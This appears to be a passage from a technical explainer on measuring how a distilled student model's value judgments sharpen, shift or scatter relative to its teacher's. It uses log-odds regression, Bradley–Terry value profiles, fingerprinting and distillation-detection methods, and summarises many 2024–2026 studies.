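The KL table contains a clue that its averages hide. Student B's divergence comes mostly from dilemmas 2 and 5, where the teacher leaned most strongly, while student C's is spread fairly evenly. What distinguishes the students is how the change depends on the teacher's leaning, and a straight line can describe that:

$$\ln\frac{q_i}{1-q_i}=a+b\,\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}+e_i$$

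The student's log-odds on case *i* equal an intercept *a*, plus a slope *b* times the teacher's log-odds, plus a residual $e_i$. A faithful copy has an intercept of 0, a slope of 1 and no residuals beyond sampling error.

| | Intercept *a* | Slope *b* | Typical residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student A (faithful copy) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Student B (sharpened) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Student C (shifted) | −1.05 | 1 | 0 |
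| Student D (scattered) | 0 | 1 | 1.07 |

A slope above 1 means sharpening, because the student's log-odds grow faster than the teacher's in both directions. A slope between 0 and 1 means the student is more hesitant than the teacher. The intercept is the student's log-odds on a case where the teacher is evenly split, so a value away from 0 means a directional shift. Student C's intercept of −1.05 means it calls such a case acceptable 26% of the time. Large residuals around the fitted line mean scatter.

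Real students will usually show both sharpening and drift. Suppose a student has a slope of 3 and an intercept of −1.05. Its probability is 0.50 where the teacher's log-odds are 1.05/3 = 0.35, which is a teacher probability of 0.59. So the student reverses the teacher's leaning only on cases where the teacher's probability is between 0.50 and 0.59.

The statistician David Cox proposed this method in 1958 for checking probability forecasts. If a forecaster's probabilities are right, a regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the forecasts has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. Medical statisticians still use Cox's calibration slope and intercept to check risk scores. Here the teacher's probabilities replace the forecasts, and the student's verdicts replace the outcomes. Applying the method to distillation is an adaptation of standard statistics, not an established test, and there is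 no agreed slope at which a student counts as sharpened.

Cox's version fits a logistic regression to the individual verdicts instead of first converting each case's verdicts to log-odds. This is better in practice because log-odds are infinite when a student gives the same verdict every time on a case, and logistic regression can still use such cases.

Even a perfect copy has residuals because of sampling error. If a model's judgment probability is 0.60 and the tester asks it 30 times, the estimated log-odds have a standard error of about 0.37. A mixed-effects logistic regression lets each case have its own deviation from the line and estimates how much those deviations vary beyond what sampling explains, which is the figure to report as scatter.

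Without the fit, lower average entropy is weak evidence of sharpening unless the student also leans the same way as the teacher on each case. Sharpening lowers entropy, but so can other changes. In the example, average entropy per dilemma is 0.65 nats for the teacher, 0.45 for B, the sharpened student, and 0.56 for both C and D. Student C's shift pushed most of its judgments further from an even split, and D's scattered changes happened to do the same on average.

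### Coding verdicts by the value they favour

A directional shift shows only if "acceptable" favours the same value in every case. Suppose the tester adds five dilemmas about telling a hurtful truth, where "acceptable" favours honesty, and the teacher's five probabilities are the same as before. Student C, which has moved towards honesty throughout, is 1.05 below the teacher in log-odds on the old dilemmas and 1.05 above on the new ones. The line through all ten has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, and every point lies 1.05 above or below it, so the consistent shift looks like pure scatter.

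Coding each verdict by the value it favours before fitting anything, for example 1 for kindness and 0 for honesty, fixes the problem and returns the intercept to −1.05. Sharpening looks the same under either coding.

A set that contains both kinds of dilemma also lets the tester distinguish a student that has moved towards honesty from one that just calls everything less acceptable, which the original five dilemmas alone can't do. The tester can keep the original coding and fit one intercept for the kind lies and another for the hurtful truths. Opposite intercepts indicate a shift between the values, while equal ones indicate general strictness.

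Most sets involve several pairs of values, such as loyalty against fairness. Each pair also needs its own intercept, because a shift towards loyalty in one pair and a shift towards honesty in another have no common sign.

### Noise in the teacher's estimates

Chance errors in the teacher's estimated probabilities make the slope too flat. Some cases look more lopsided than they are because of an unusual sample, and the student's answers don't follow those accidents. The expected slope is roughly

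$$b\times\frac{V}{V+E}$$

where *V* is the variance of the teacher's true log-odds across cases and *E* is the average variance of the chance errors. For the five dilemmas *V* is 0.36. With 30 answers per case *E* is about 0.15, so about 71% of the slope survives.

| Teacher answers per case | Perfect copy (true slope 1) | Mildly sharpened (1.4) | Student B (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 1.4 |
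| 30 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 1.25 | 2.7 |

With 30 answers per case, a student that has sharpened by a factor of 1.4 looks like a perfect copy of its teacher, and a perfect copy looks less decisive than the teacher. The problem is worse for edge cases than for ordinary questions because the log-odds of edge cases lie close together, which makes *V* small.

The flattening can also create a false shift. If the teacher's log-odds averaged 1 instead of roughly 0, a perfect copy measured with 30 answers per case would have an intercept of about 0.29, which would look like a slight shift towards the verdict the teacher favoured. Errors in the student's estimates do less harm because they add to the residuals but leave the slope right on average.

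A simple correction uses two independent samples from the teacher, $T_1$ and $T_2$. With *S* as the student's log-odds and each covariance taken across cases, the corrected slope is

$$\hat b=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(S,T_2)}{\mathrm{cov}(T_1,T_2)}$$

The chance errors in the two samples are unrelated, so the denominator reflects only real differences between cases. Economists use this method, called instrumental variables, for badly measured quantities. The tester could ask the teacher about each case 60 times and split the answers into two halves of 30. The line for student B against the first half has a slope of about 2.1. The line for the second half against the first has a slope of 0.71, although the teacher has not changed. Dividing 2.1 by 0.71 recovers a slope of about 3. The tester can then swap the halves, repeat the calculation and average the two results.

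Adding half a verdict to each count keeps the log-odds finite for cases with unanimous answers. The correction becomes unstable when the teacher's leanings barely differ from case to case, because its denominator is then close to zero. This is another reason to choose cases with a wide range of leanings.

### Why students sharpen or shift

The simplest cause of sharpening is the way the developer collects the training answers. Suppose the teacher calls a lie acceptable 70% of the time. If the developer records only the teacher's most likely answer, every training example for that case has the answer "acceptable", and the best-fitting student gives that answer 100% of the time. If the developer samples many answers at a temperature of 1, about 70% of them are "acceptable", and the best-fitting student gives that answer 70% of the time. Other methods have intermediate effects. Sampling at a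 temperature of 0.5 raises the share from 70% to 84%, and keeping the majority of three answers raises it to 78%.

Distillation on full probabilities has its own temperature setting, which is easy to confuse with this one. It divides the raw scores of both teacher and student before they are compared, so the loss is still lowest when the two match exactly, and the setting doesn't push the student to be more certain than the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues set it to 1 because that produced the best students.

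Mixing in other training data can produce drift even if the student learns perfectly. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained students partly on the teacher's probabilities and partly on the actual next token in the text. The best weight for the teacher ranged from 0.2 for weak teachers to between 0.8 and 1 for some strong ones. The combined loss is lowest when the student's probabilities are a weighted average of the teacher's probabilities and the frequencies in the text. If the teacher gives a 60% probability that a lie is acceptable, similar passages in the text call it acceptable 90% of the time, and the teacher's weight is 0.6, the ideal student gives a probability of 72%. On this case alone, the student would look sharper than its teacher, but if the text leaned toward "acceptable" across all the cases, the student's answers would shift in that direction overall.

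A teacher that sees more than the student can also pass on too much certainty. In on-policy self-distillation, the same model serves as teacher and student, but the teacher also gets extra material such as a worked solution. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that the student learns the teacher's certainty without the evidence behind it. They asked Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B to state their confidence in answers to science questions and tool-use tasks, before and after training with two such methods. Average stated confidence rose in all eight comparisons, for instance from 0.90 to 0.97 for Qwen on science.

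Confidence rose in the paper's results, but accuracy rose by more, so the gap between them shrank in all eight comparisons, from 59 to 48 percentage points in the Qwen example. The models stayed badly overconfident, but the figures don't support the paper's conclusion that the methods made overconfidence worse. Stated confidence also differs from judgment probability, since a model can report 97% confidence and still change its answer when asked again.

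Developers often give a teacher written principles while it produces training data, and those principles may settle value judgments on which the teacher would otherwise waver. A student trained on that data would then look sharper than the teacher without the principles, even though it closely copies the teacher with them.

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, however, found that students' entropy rose at some positions during training. *Distilling What Matters* (Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty, 2026) may reconcile the findings. It proves that, under conditions that include the student converging on the teacher, the student's entropy moves towards the teacher's, whether it started higher or lower. A student that starts out more certain than its teacher must therefore become less certain at some point, which would explain the rise.

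The training method in the same paper could cause problems on edge cases because Sengupta and colleagues treat an uncertain teacher as an unreliable one. Where the teacher is less certain than the student, their loss switches from the forward to the reverse KL divergence, and one version also pushes the student to become more confident. A second component skips training on a batch if the teacher seems unusually uncertain and the student doesn't. This makes sense for facts and code, where uncertainty often signals an error, and the method did improve average scores on several benchmarks. On an edge case, though, the teacher's uncertainty is part of what the student should copy. A student trained this way might sharpen on such cases, or just keep the judgment it had before distillation. The paper didn't test value questions, so this is a prediction.

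### Training on a known mixture of opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, ran the most direct experiment on how training data affects the strength of a value preference. They controlled the mix of opinions in the training data and measured the mix in the model's output. The main part of the experiment did not involve a teacher model.

The researchers took multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and kept those on which the most common answers of two groups fell on opposite sides of the scale. There were 200 such questions for Democrats and Republicans, 156 for people with more and less education, and 104 for evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They used half of each set for training, replacing each question with 25 rewordings. They then built eleven versions of the training data, in which the first group's answer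 was treated as correct for 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the examples.

They trained three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in five ways. All five began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers, and one ended there. The second added direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a chosen answer relative to a rejected one. The third instead added group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model produces several answers and learns from those that score above average. The other two added both, in opposite orders. Every stage before the last used an even mixture.

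The agreement score is the share of the model's answers that match the first group, leaving out answers that match neither. With *p* as the share of the first group's answers in the training data, the amplification score is

$$\mathrm{Amp}(p)=\begin{cases}\mathrm{Agr}(p)-p & \text{if } p>0.5\\ p-\mathrm{Agr}(p) & \text{if } p<0.5\end{cases}$$

A positive score means the model is more one-sided than its data. After supervised fine-tuning on data in which 60% of the answers were Democratic, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with Democrats 72% of the time, an amplification of 12 points. When 80% of the answers came from the more educated group, it agreed with that group 97% of the time.

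The amplification scores in the table are averages over the three models and three pairs of groups. Confidence is 1 minus normalised entropy, so a confidence of 1 means certainty.

| Training | Amplification, questions in training | Amplification, other questions | Confidence after an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | +15 | −5 | below 0.25 |
| Then DPO | +17 | −7 | about 0.7 |
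| Then GRPO | +9 | −8 | about 0.5 |
| Then DPO, then GRPO | +4 | −10 | over 0.9 |
| Then GRPO, then DPO | +13 | −9 | nearly 0.8 |

On the questions covered in training, 44 of the 45 combinations of model, groups and method showed amplification. The exception was Qwen on the education questions after GRPO and then DPO. On questions not covered in training, the models moved towards the majority in the data, but usually by less than the data leaned. The amplification persisted when the random seed or prompt wording changed, and it also appeared when training started from models that had already learned to follow instructions.

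The amplification score counts only the model's most probable answer, so it can be high even when the model has not sharpened. Suppose a model learned the 60% mixture perfectly and gave the first group's answer a probability of 0.60 on every question. Its most probable answer would always match that group, so its agreement score would be 100% and its amplification 40 points. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the full probabilities. Amplification fell for all five methods, most for fine-tuning alone, where the models had been least certain. It remained positive on average, so counting only the most probable answer does not explain all of the amplification.

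The opposite mistake is possible with DPO followed by GRPO, which had the lowest amplification and the highest confidence. On a two-option question, a confidence of 0.9 means that one answer has a probability of about 0.99. Suppose a model is nearly certain of one group's answer on 60% of the questions and of the other group's on the rest. Its average would match a 60% mixture exactly, even though its probabilities wouldn't match that mixture on any individual question. In a comparison of teacher and student, that would be a large amount of scatter, which only a case-by-case comparison would find.

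Reasoning reduced the amplification. When the models learned to write out their reasoning and did so before answering, agreement stayed close to the mixture in the data. But confidence in the final answer was close to 1 for every mixture, as expected, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer by that point. The researchers generated one chain of reasoning per question and always took the most probable next token, so the experiment doesn't show how often sampled chains would have reached the other answer.

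In a further experiment, the researchers gave Llama a preference for one party and then trained it on a second mixture. More supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture removed the preference, however strong it had been. DPO on an even mixture left it nearly unchanged, and removing a strong preference with DPO required a clear majority of opposing answers. If the same holds for students, one trained by preference methods such as DPO may keep more of its original judgments than one trained by supervised fine-tuning.

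### Preferences that spread through unrelated tasks

The last part of the study does use distillation. For each pair of groups and each training method, the researchers chose two Llama teachers with opposite preferences, such as one that agreed with Democrats 72% of the time and one that agreed with them 26% of the time. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from a dataset of sentence puzzles, general-knowledge questions or school mathematics, with no survey questions. The researchers then trained three smaller models, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, on those answers.

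The preference gap is the agreement score of the first teacher's student minus that of the second teacher's student, so anything the two students gained equally from the task cancels out. The average gap was positive for every training method, pair of groups, dataset and student model, and also on survey questions that the teachers had never trained on. It was largest when the teachers were trained with GRPO after fine-tuning, and smallest when they were trained with DPO after fine-tuning. Among the student models, Qwen showed the smallest gap.

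The transfer between families is surprising because in Cloud and colleagues' number-string experiments, a preference passed only between models that shared a base. The training material may explain the difference. Answers to general-knowledge questions and worked math solutions carry far more meaning than number strings, so they could reflect a teacher's outlook in ways that any student can learn.

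A positive gap shows that some of the preference passed to the students, but not that they copied it faithfully. Two students that agreed with Democrats 52% and 48% of the time would also have a positive gap, even though they had lost most of their teachers' leaning. The slope of the student's log-odds against the teacher's would distinguish faithful copying from a weakened preference.

### The same priorities with different severity

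A model can also change how harshly it judges while ranking its values in almost the same order. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) found this pattern by comparing each model's judgments across English and Chinese. Nine models judged whether the narrator had done wrong in 847 dilemmas from the Reddit forum about bad behaviour and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese dataset. Each model judged every dilemma in all four combinations of story language and reasoning language.

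The analysis resembles the line fit, except that the predictors describe the dilemma instead of another model's judgment. Five language models scored each dilemma on moral dimensions such as care, loyalty and equality. For each model and language combination, the researchers then fitted

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{1-P(\text{wrong})}=\beta_0+\sum_d \beta_d\,x_d$$

where $x_d$ is the dilemma's score on dimension *d*. The intercept $\beta_0$ measures general harshness, and each coefficient $\beta_d$ measures how much a dimension pushes the verdict towards "wrong" or away from it.

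The order of the coefficients hardly changed between language combinations, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 and none below 0.82. The intercept moved much more, mainly with the language of the reasoning. Switching that language changed the share of "wrong" verdicts on the Reddit dilemmas by an average of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for switching the language of the story. Models were usually more lenient in Chinese. If the English version were the teacher and the Chinese version the student, this would be a directional shift towards leniency.

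The rank correlation can't rule out sharpening, because tripling every coefficient would leave their order unchanged. It also gives little information about individual dilemmas. Each model gave one answer per dilemma at a temperature of 0. On the dataset where it was less stable, each model changed between 16% and 37% of its verdicts when the language changed.

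## Value profiles and behavioral fingerprints

A value profile summarizes which values a model favours when they conflict. One example is the order of moral dimensions that barely changed between English and Chinese. A profile is easier to act on than a thousand changed probabilities, and the evidence supports using one, within limits. A behavioral fingerprint is a pattern of responses that identifies a model or its ancestry. There is little evidence that a student whose replies still carry its teacher's habits has also kept the teacher's judgments.

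### From judgments to a ranking

To build a profile, a tester labels each option in a dilemma with the value it serves and counts how often the model chooses each value. Suppose a set has 60 dilemmas for each pairing of honesty, kindness and loyalty, and a model answers each dilemma once.

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| Honesty against kindness | 36 to 24 |
| Kindness against loyalty | 40 to 20 |
| Honesty against loyalty | 45 to 15 |

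The simplest score is the win rate. Honesty wins 81 of its 120 dilemmas (68%), kindness 64 (53%) and loyalty 35 (29%). But a value's win rate depends on which values it is paired with. If the set had more dilemmas between honesty and loyalty and fewer between honesty and kindness, honesty would score higher without any change in the model.

The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each value a strength θ, so that

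$$P(v\text{ beats }u)=\frac{\theta_v}{\theta_v+\theta_u}$$

Strengths of 3 for honesty, 2 for kindness and 1 for loyalty fit the table exactly. Honesty beats kindness 3/5 of the time (36 in 60), kindness beats loyalty 2/3 of the time (40 in 60) and honesty beats loyalty 3/4 of the time (45 in 60). The log-odds that honesty beats kindness are ln 3 − ln 2, or 0.41, so the logarithms of the strengths are on the same scale as the line fit. Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve but update after every contest, so they depend on the order of the contests. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses bootstrapped Elo ratings, which combine results from many random resamples.

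Each option in a dilemma usually serves several values. For *DailyDilemmas* (2024), Chiu, Jiang and Choi had GPT-4 write everyday dilemmas and list the values behind each option. In one, a friend has worked hard on a dish you dislike, and you can eat it out of care or leave it out of honesty. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) takes a more complex example from the same dataset, in which Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status publicly. Disclosure serves honesty, vulnerability, courage, empathy, compassion and love, while silence serves self, independence and privacy.

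If every value on the chosen side counts as beating every value on the other, Emma's one decision produces 18 wins. Those wins are not independent, so a tester estimating the margin of error should resample whole dilemmas rather than single wins. The decision also can't show whether honesty or compassion mattered more, so the tester needs other dilemmas that separate the two.

### How reliable the instruments are

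*DailyDilemmas* contains 1,360 dilemmas, 80 from each of 17 topics, and covers 301 values. The researchers started with more than 50,000 dilemmas and dropped any value that appeared in fewer than 100 of them. A value that barely met this threshold would appear in about three of the final dilemmas, far too few to score separately. The researchers therefore grouped the values under broader headings from five theories. They scored each heading by how often a model selected it minus how often the model neglected it, normalised for how common the heading was. Truthfulness scored +9.4% for GPT-4-turbo and −9.7% for Mixtral-8x7B.

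Their checks concern realism more than reliability. They matched each of 30 Reddit posts with the three most similar dilemmas and judged about half of the 90 to be really similar. For five of the posts, about 60% of GPT-4's values also appeared in the top comments.

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced LitmusValues, which uses only 16 classes of value and computes Elo ratings from 3,000 dilemmas facing an AI system. In one, the AI must decide whether to report another AI that is faking results in promising medical trials. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and labelled the options. Human annotators checked 150 of the dilemmas and gave the labels an average score of 4.25 out of 5 for fit. Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.61.

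The team also measured how well the rankings agreed across five contexts, such as healthcare and education. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.69 for GPT-4o. When the researchers instead asked the models which values mattered more, agreement across five wordings of the question was lower, at 0.55 and 0.63. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked but first when they had to choose. A value profile for a drift test should therefore be based on a model's choices rather than its stated priorities.

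*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures values in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. It has 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated environments and covers 332 value dimensions from 28 psychological inventories and similar systems. A judge model scores the agent's actions for each of two conflicting values, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns the results into a ranking. Psychologists reviewed every task and scoring guide. But each task tests only two values, so each dimension appears in about 26 tasks on average. The study's roughly 60,000 runs also average about one per model per task, too few to measure how often an agent would favour the same value on a second attempt.

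*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 instruments for measuring values or cultural orientation in language models and found reliability statistics for only three. In its test of 20 models, the order of the models stayed stable across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, but their scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. A teacher's published score therefore can't serve as a baseline for a student tested under different conditions.

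The form of the test can matter even more. Didenko and colleagues cite a study in which questionnaire answers and free-text choices from the same models had a median rank correlation of 0.04. Dong and colleagues tested four models on matching items, presented as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks, and the two formats produced strikingly different profiles. If the student will work as an agent, the tester should profile both student and teacher as agents.

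Judge models can also disagree widely in their ratings. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) had several models rate how strongly texts supported or opposed a value, on a scale from −10 to 10. For the same text and value, their ratings ranged from strongly negative to positive. Ranking the texts gave steadier results that were closer to human labels, which is a reason to build profiles from comparisons between competing values.

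### What a profile adds

A profile pools evidence that is too weak to use case by case. Suppose the teacher has a 60% chance of choosing honesty over kindness on each of the 60 dilemmas, the student has a 50% chance, and the tester asks both models ten times per dilemma. The standard error of the difference on a single dilemma is about 22 percentage points, too large to detect the 10-point drop, but the standard error of the average difference across all 60 is about 3 points, which is small enough.

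A Bradley–Terry fit also shows the direction of a shift, and it needs fewer estimates than the line fit. With sixteen values, the line fit would need an intercept for each of the 120 pairs. The Bradley–Terry fit needs only 15 differences in strength, because it combines information across pairs. For example, comparisons with loyalty and with honesty both help to estimate the strength of kindness.

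The fit assumes that the values can be placed on one scale. If a model prefers honesty to kindness, kindness to loyalty and loyalty to honesty, all by equal margins, the fit gives all three the same strength, and the profile looks like that of a model with no preferences. Comparing the fitted win rates with the observed ones for each pair reveals such a cycle.

### Two models with the same profile

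A profile can stay the same even if the student reverses the teacher's judgments. Suppose 30 of the honesty-against-kindness dilemmas are about friends and 30 are about work. The teacher chooses kindness with friends and honesty at work, and the student does the opposite.

| Dilemmas | Teacher chooses honesty | Student chooses honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 30 about friends | 9 (30%) | 27 (90%) |
| 30 about work | 27 (90%) | 9 (30%) |
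| All 60 | 36 (60%) | 36 (60%) |

Both models choose honesty 36 times in 60. If they also match on the other two pairs, their win rates, strengths and rankings are identical. Yet if the percentages hold for every dilemma in a group, the models' modal verdicts differ on all 60. A single answer from the student matches one from the teacher 34% of the time, while two answers from the teacher match 70% of the time. A line through the log-odds would have a slope of −1, so a tester with data for each case would see the reversal. With only the profile, the tester would have to guess that friends and work needed separate scores.

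Rankings also don't show sharpening, because cubing every strength leaves the order unchanged. In *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash Lite and GPT-5 Nano both put security first, universalism second and benevolence third, but security lost 10.2% of its contests in the Gemini model and only 3.0% in the GPT model. Ranks can also exaggerate small changes. Security and universalism were only about three percentage points apart in the Gemini model, so a small shift could have swapped them.

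### Profiles that unrelated models share

A student's ranking may match its teacher's simply because most models rank values similarly. Dong and colleagues found that care or loyalty came first among five moral foundations in 11 of 14 agents. Four models from three developers (two Claude models, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.5) produced the same one of 120 possible orders. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports similar convergence among ten American and Chinese models. Each model's scores also correlated at 0.954 or higher between English and Chinese versions of a questionnaire. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, found mostly stable moral profiles within and across six platforms.

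A high correlation between teacher and student therefore means little until the tester has compared the teacher with some unrelated models. The most informative values are those on which models disagree. With LitmusValues, all the flagship models ranked privacy first or second, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked care in their top three while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked it tenth and eleventh. For a student of DeepSeek V3, a high rank for care would be better evidence of copying than a high rank for privacy.

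### Profiles across model generations

Several studies have followed profiles from one release to the next. According to Kaplan, Naser (2026) traced changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models, but neither that study nor similar ones stated the smallest change they could detect. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether a small difference between editions is noise, or whether a finding of no difference only means that the test was too coarse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou came closer to providing it in an earlier comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which also reported that answers from the same version disagreed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

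*The Moving Target* compares its results with a no-drift baseline. It tests three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on five trustworthiness benchmarks with three prompt templates, for 36,000 decisions in all. The average change between consecutive generations was well above the baseline. However, the benchmarks test trustworthiness in general, so the result is only indirect evidence about edge cases.

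The largest of these studies, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), measured both the spread and the centre of each model's values. It put 150,000 queries, based on survey items in 625 scenarios, to each of 106 models and placed the answers in a space of ten basic values. In later releases of the GPT, Qwen and Llama families, the answers formed tighter clusters and the centres of the clusters moved. Instruction tuning also tightened the clusters and moved their centres within a single generation.

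The paper's dispersion figures rise from 0.099 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.116 for GPT-4o and 0.150 for GPT-5, so the tightening in the GPT family seems to come mainly from the contrast with GPT-2. Dispersion also combines how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same question again with how much they differ between scenarios. Only the variation on repeated questions would fall if the model had sharpened.

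None of this can be attributed to distillation, because a new release differs from the last in its pretraining data, its tuning and often its size, and an earlier release was not necessarily its teacher. Chiu and colleagues noticed that Gemma 3 12B ranked values much like the older and larger Gemma 2 27B, and suggested distillation as one possible explanation. Similar training data or tuning would also explain it.

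### Refusals, rare prompts, token habits and style

Fingerprinting tests directly whether one model is derived from another. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, define a fingerprint as something intrinsic to a model, unlike a watermark, which a developer embeds on purpose. Some methods called fingerprinting are watermarks by this definition. In these methods, the owner trains the model to give a secret answer to a rare prompt, then checks whether a suspect model gives it too. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, compared two such methods on 48 cases of derived models, and the methods succeeded only 52% and 58% of the time.

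Xu and Sheng's method uses refusals, but it needs access to the model's internals. They ran harmful and harmless prompts through a model, averaged its internal activations for each kind, and took the direction from one average to the other as the fingerprint. Two fingerprints that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and unrelated models scored close to 0. The method matched all 76 derived models to the right family, but those models were compressed, fine-tuned or merged versions of their bases, not distilled students.

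*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) records each model's 20 most likely next tokens on 250 fixed prompts and measures the overlap between models. Prompts about obscure facts and prompts in particular languages separated models better than prompts about common knowledge. The test included five students that DeepSeek had trained from Qwen and Llama base models on the outputs of its R1 model. Among 33 candidates, the student's own base model ranked first for one student and second for the other four.

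Style can distinguish even closely related models. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on replies to 799 open-ended prompts. With one model from each of eight families, the classifier identified the correct model 81% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. Its accuracy was still 56% after another model had paraphrased the replies and the researchers had removed formatting and punctuation.

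### Finding the teacher

The strongest results on distilled models come from Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*. A student tends to find its teacher's text unusually predictable, but it also finds simple text predictable, whoever wrote it. The researchers correct for this with a reference model, ideally an earlier version of the student. For a text *y* by a candidate teacher, the score is

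$$f(y)=\ell_R(y)-\ell_S(y)$$

where $\ell$ is the average negative log-probability per token, *R* is the reference and *S* is the student. A high score means that training made this text more predictable, and the candidate with the highest scores is the likely teacher.

The researchers trained small students on three teachers' answers to mathematics prompts. The method identified the right teacher for all 19 students whose performance had improved. Without the reference, the same measure was right 29% of the time for one teacher and never for the other two. The method also identified R1, from ten candidates, as the teacher of all seven public models that had learned from it. In one run, it could identify the teacher after the student had trained on 32 examples.

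It has clear limits. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, accuracy fell to zero. Deciding whether any of the candidates had taught a student was also harder than picking the teacher from a list that included it. Deciding this requires a threshold, and accuracy was 83% for new students of familiar teachers but 61% for new teachers.

Rawat and colleagues also found that students of OpenAI's o1 had learned its habit of using unusual Unicode characters. Rewriting those characters in plain ASCII made o1's text less predictable for all four students, by a wider margin than for any comparison model. The habit is good evidence that a model was trained on o1's outputs, but it has nothing to do with values.

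### Why a match does not show that values were kept

DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama student appears in three of these studies, which link it to different ancestors. Its refusal fingerprint has a similarity of 0.53 to 0.63 with those of compressed, fine-tuned and merged Llama models, and its token habits are also close to Llama's. Rawat and colleagues' test matches it to R1. Both matches are correct, because the student began as Llama and learned from R1. But these matches don't show whether its judgment of a white lie comes from Llama, R1 or neither.

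Two models may match even if they have no common ancestor. Wu and colleagues compared models that were trained on identical data but shared no weights. After a correction for shared vocabulary, these models had an overlap of 0.35, slightly more than the 0.33 between fine-tuned models and their bases. Unrelated models scored 0.17.

Xu and Sheng provide the clearest evidence that a fingerprint can persist after a model's values change. They tested two models whose safety training someone had undone. Such tampering changes a model's judgments about which requests to refuse, yet the refusal fingerprints kept a similarity of about 0.5 to the original's, far above the researchers' suggested threshold of 0.2 for a match. The similarity did fall, but it can't serve as a measure of changed values, because DeepSeek's student had a similar score for a different reason.

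A mismatch does not prove drift either. Modarres and colleagues' classifier could tell a teacher's replies from its student's 75% of the time for a Llama pair, 78% for a Gemma pair and 99.6% for a Mistral pair, where guessing would give 50%. Such differences in wording are weak evidence about judgments, as they are in two-sample tests on free text.

Fingerprinting is most useful before a drift test begins. If the student's origins are uncertain, fingerprinting can help identify its base model and the teacher to compare it with, but measuring drift still requires comparing the student's and teacher's value judgments directly.

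### Traits that turn into related ones

A test for one particular value can miss inheritance if the value changes into a neighbouring one on the way. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measure this with a trait-transfer matrix. In a version of the number-string experiment, they told a teacher that it loved, say, emerald. They then compared the student's probability of naming each of 30 colours with its probability before training. For a teacher with trait *z* and an answer *z′*, the entry is

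$$SL(z,z')=\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\ln\frac{p_{\text{after}}(z'\mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z'\mid q)}\right]$$

averaged over ten questions *q*, such as what the student's favourite colour is. Each row belongs to one teacher and each column to one answer. The diagonal shows whether the student picked up the teacher's own trait, and the other entries show what else it picked up.

A student whose teacher loved emerald could gain more on green than on emerald. In 75.3% of 900 combinations of teacher and experimental condition, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. In 56.4%, a trait from the same group did, such as another shade of red. When the teacher loved vermilion, the student's log-probability relative to a control student rose by 10.89 for red and 6.21 for scarlet, but by only 0.16 for vermilion. Testing only for vermilion would have shown almost no inheritance.

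Large entries can also come from general effects of training. Before training, the model gave blue an average probability of 88.5% among the 30 colours. Early in training, blue's probability fell for 29 of the 30 teachers, whatever the teacher's favourite colour. Zhao and Zhong therefore subtract each row's and each column's average and add back the overall average, which leaves the changes specific to each pairing of teacher and answer.

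The same design would work for values. A developer could train three students, one each from teachers that favour honesty, kindness and loyalty, then measure how each student's log Bradley–Terry strength changed for each value. Suppose the kindness teacher's student gained 0.1 on kindness and 0.7 on loyalty and lost 0.8 on honesty. A developer who tested only kindness would conclude that the student had inherited almost nothing, and would miss that much of the teacher's leaning toward kindness had become a leaning toward loyalty.

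Real teachers hold many values at once, which may complicate the pattern. When Zhao and Zhong gave a teacher two favourite colours, the student's preference often rose for one and fell for the other. This happened in 58% of pairs whose effects on the model's activations opposed each other and in 22% of pairs whose effects were aligned.

So far the evidence covers only colours, cities, animals and trees, and every student started from the same model as its teacher. It is not known whether a teacher's preference for kindness becomes a student's preference for loyalty as easily as a preference for vermilion becomes one for red. A tester with a single student can't fill in the whole matrix, but can measure one row by testing related values as well as the one the teacher was known for.

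## Controls that show what came from the teacher

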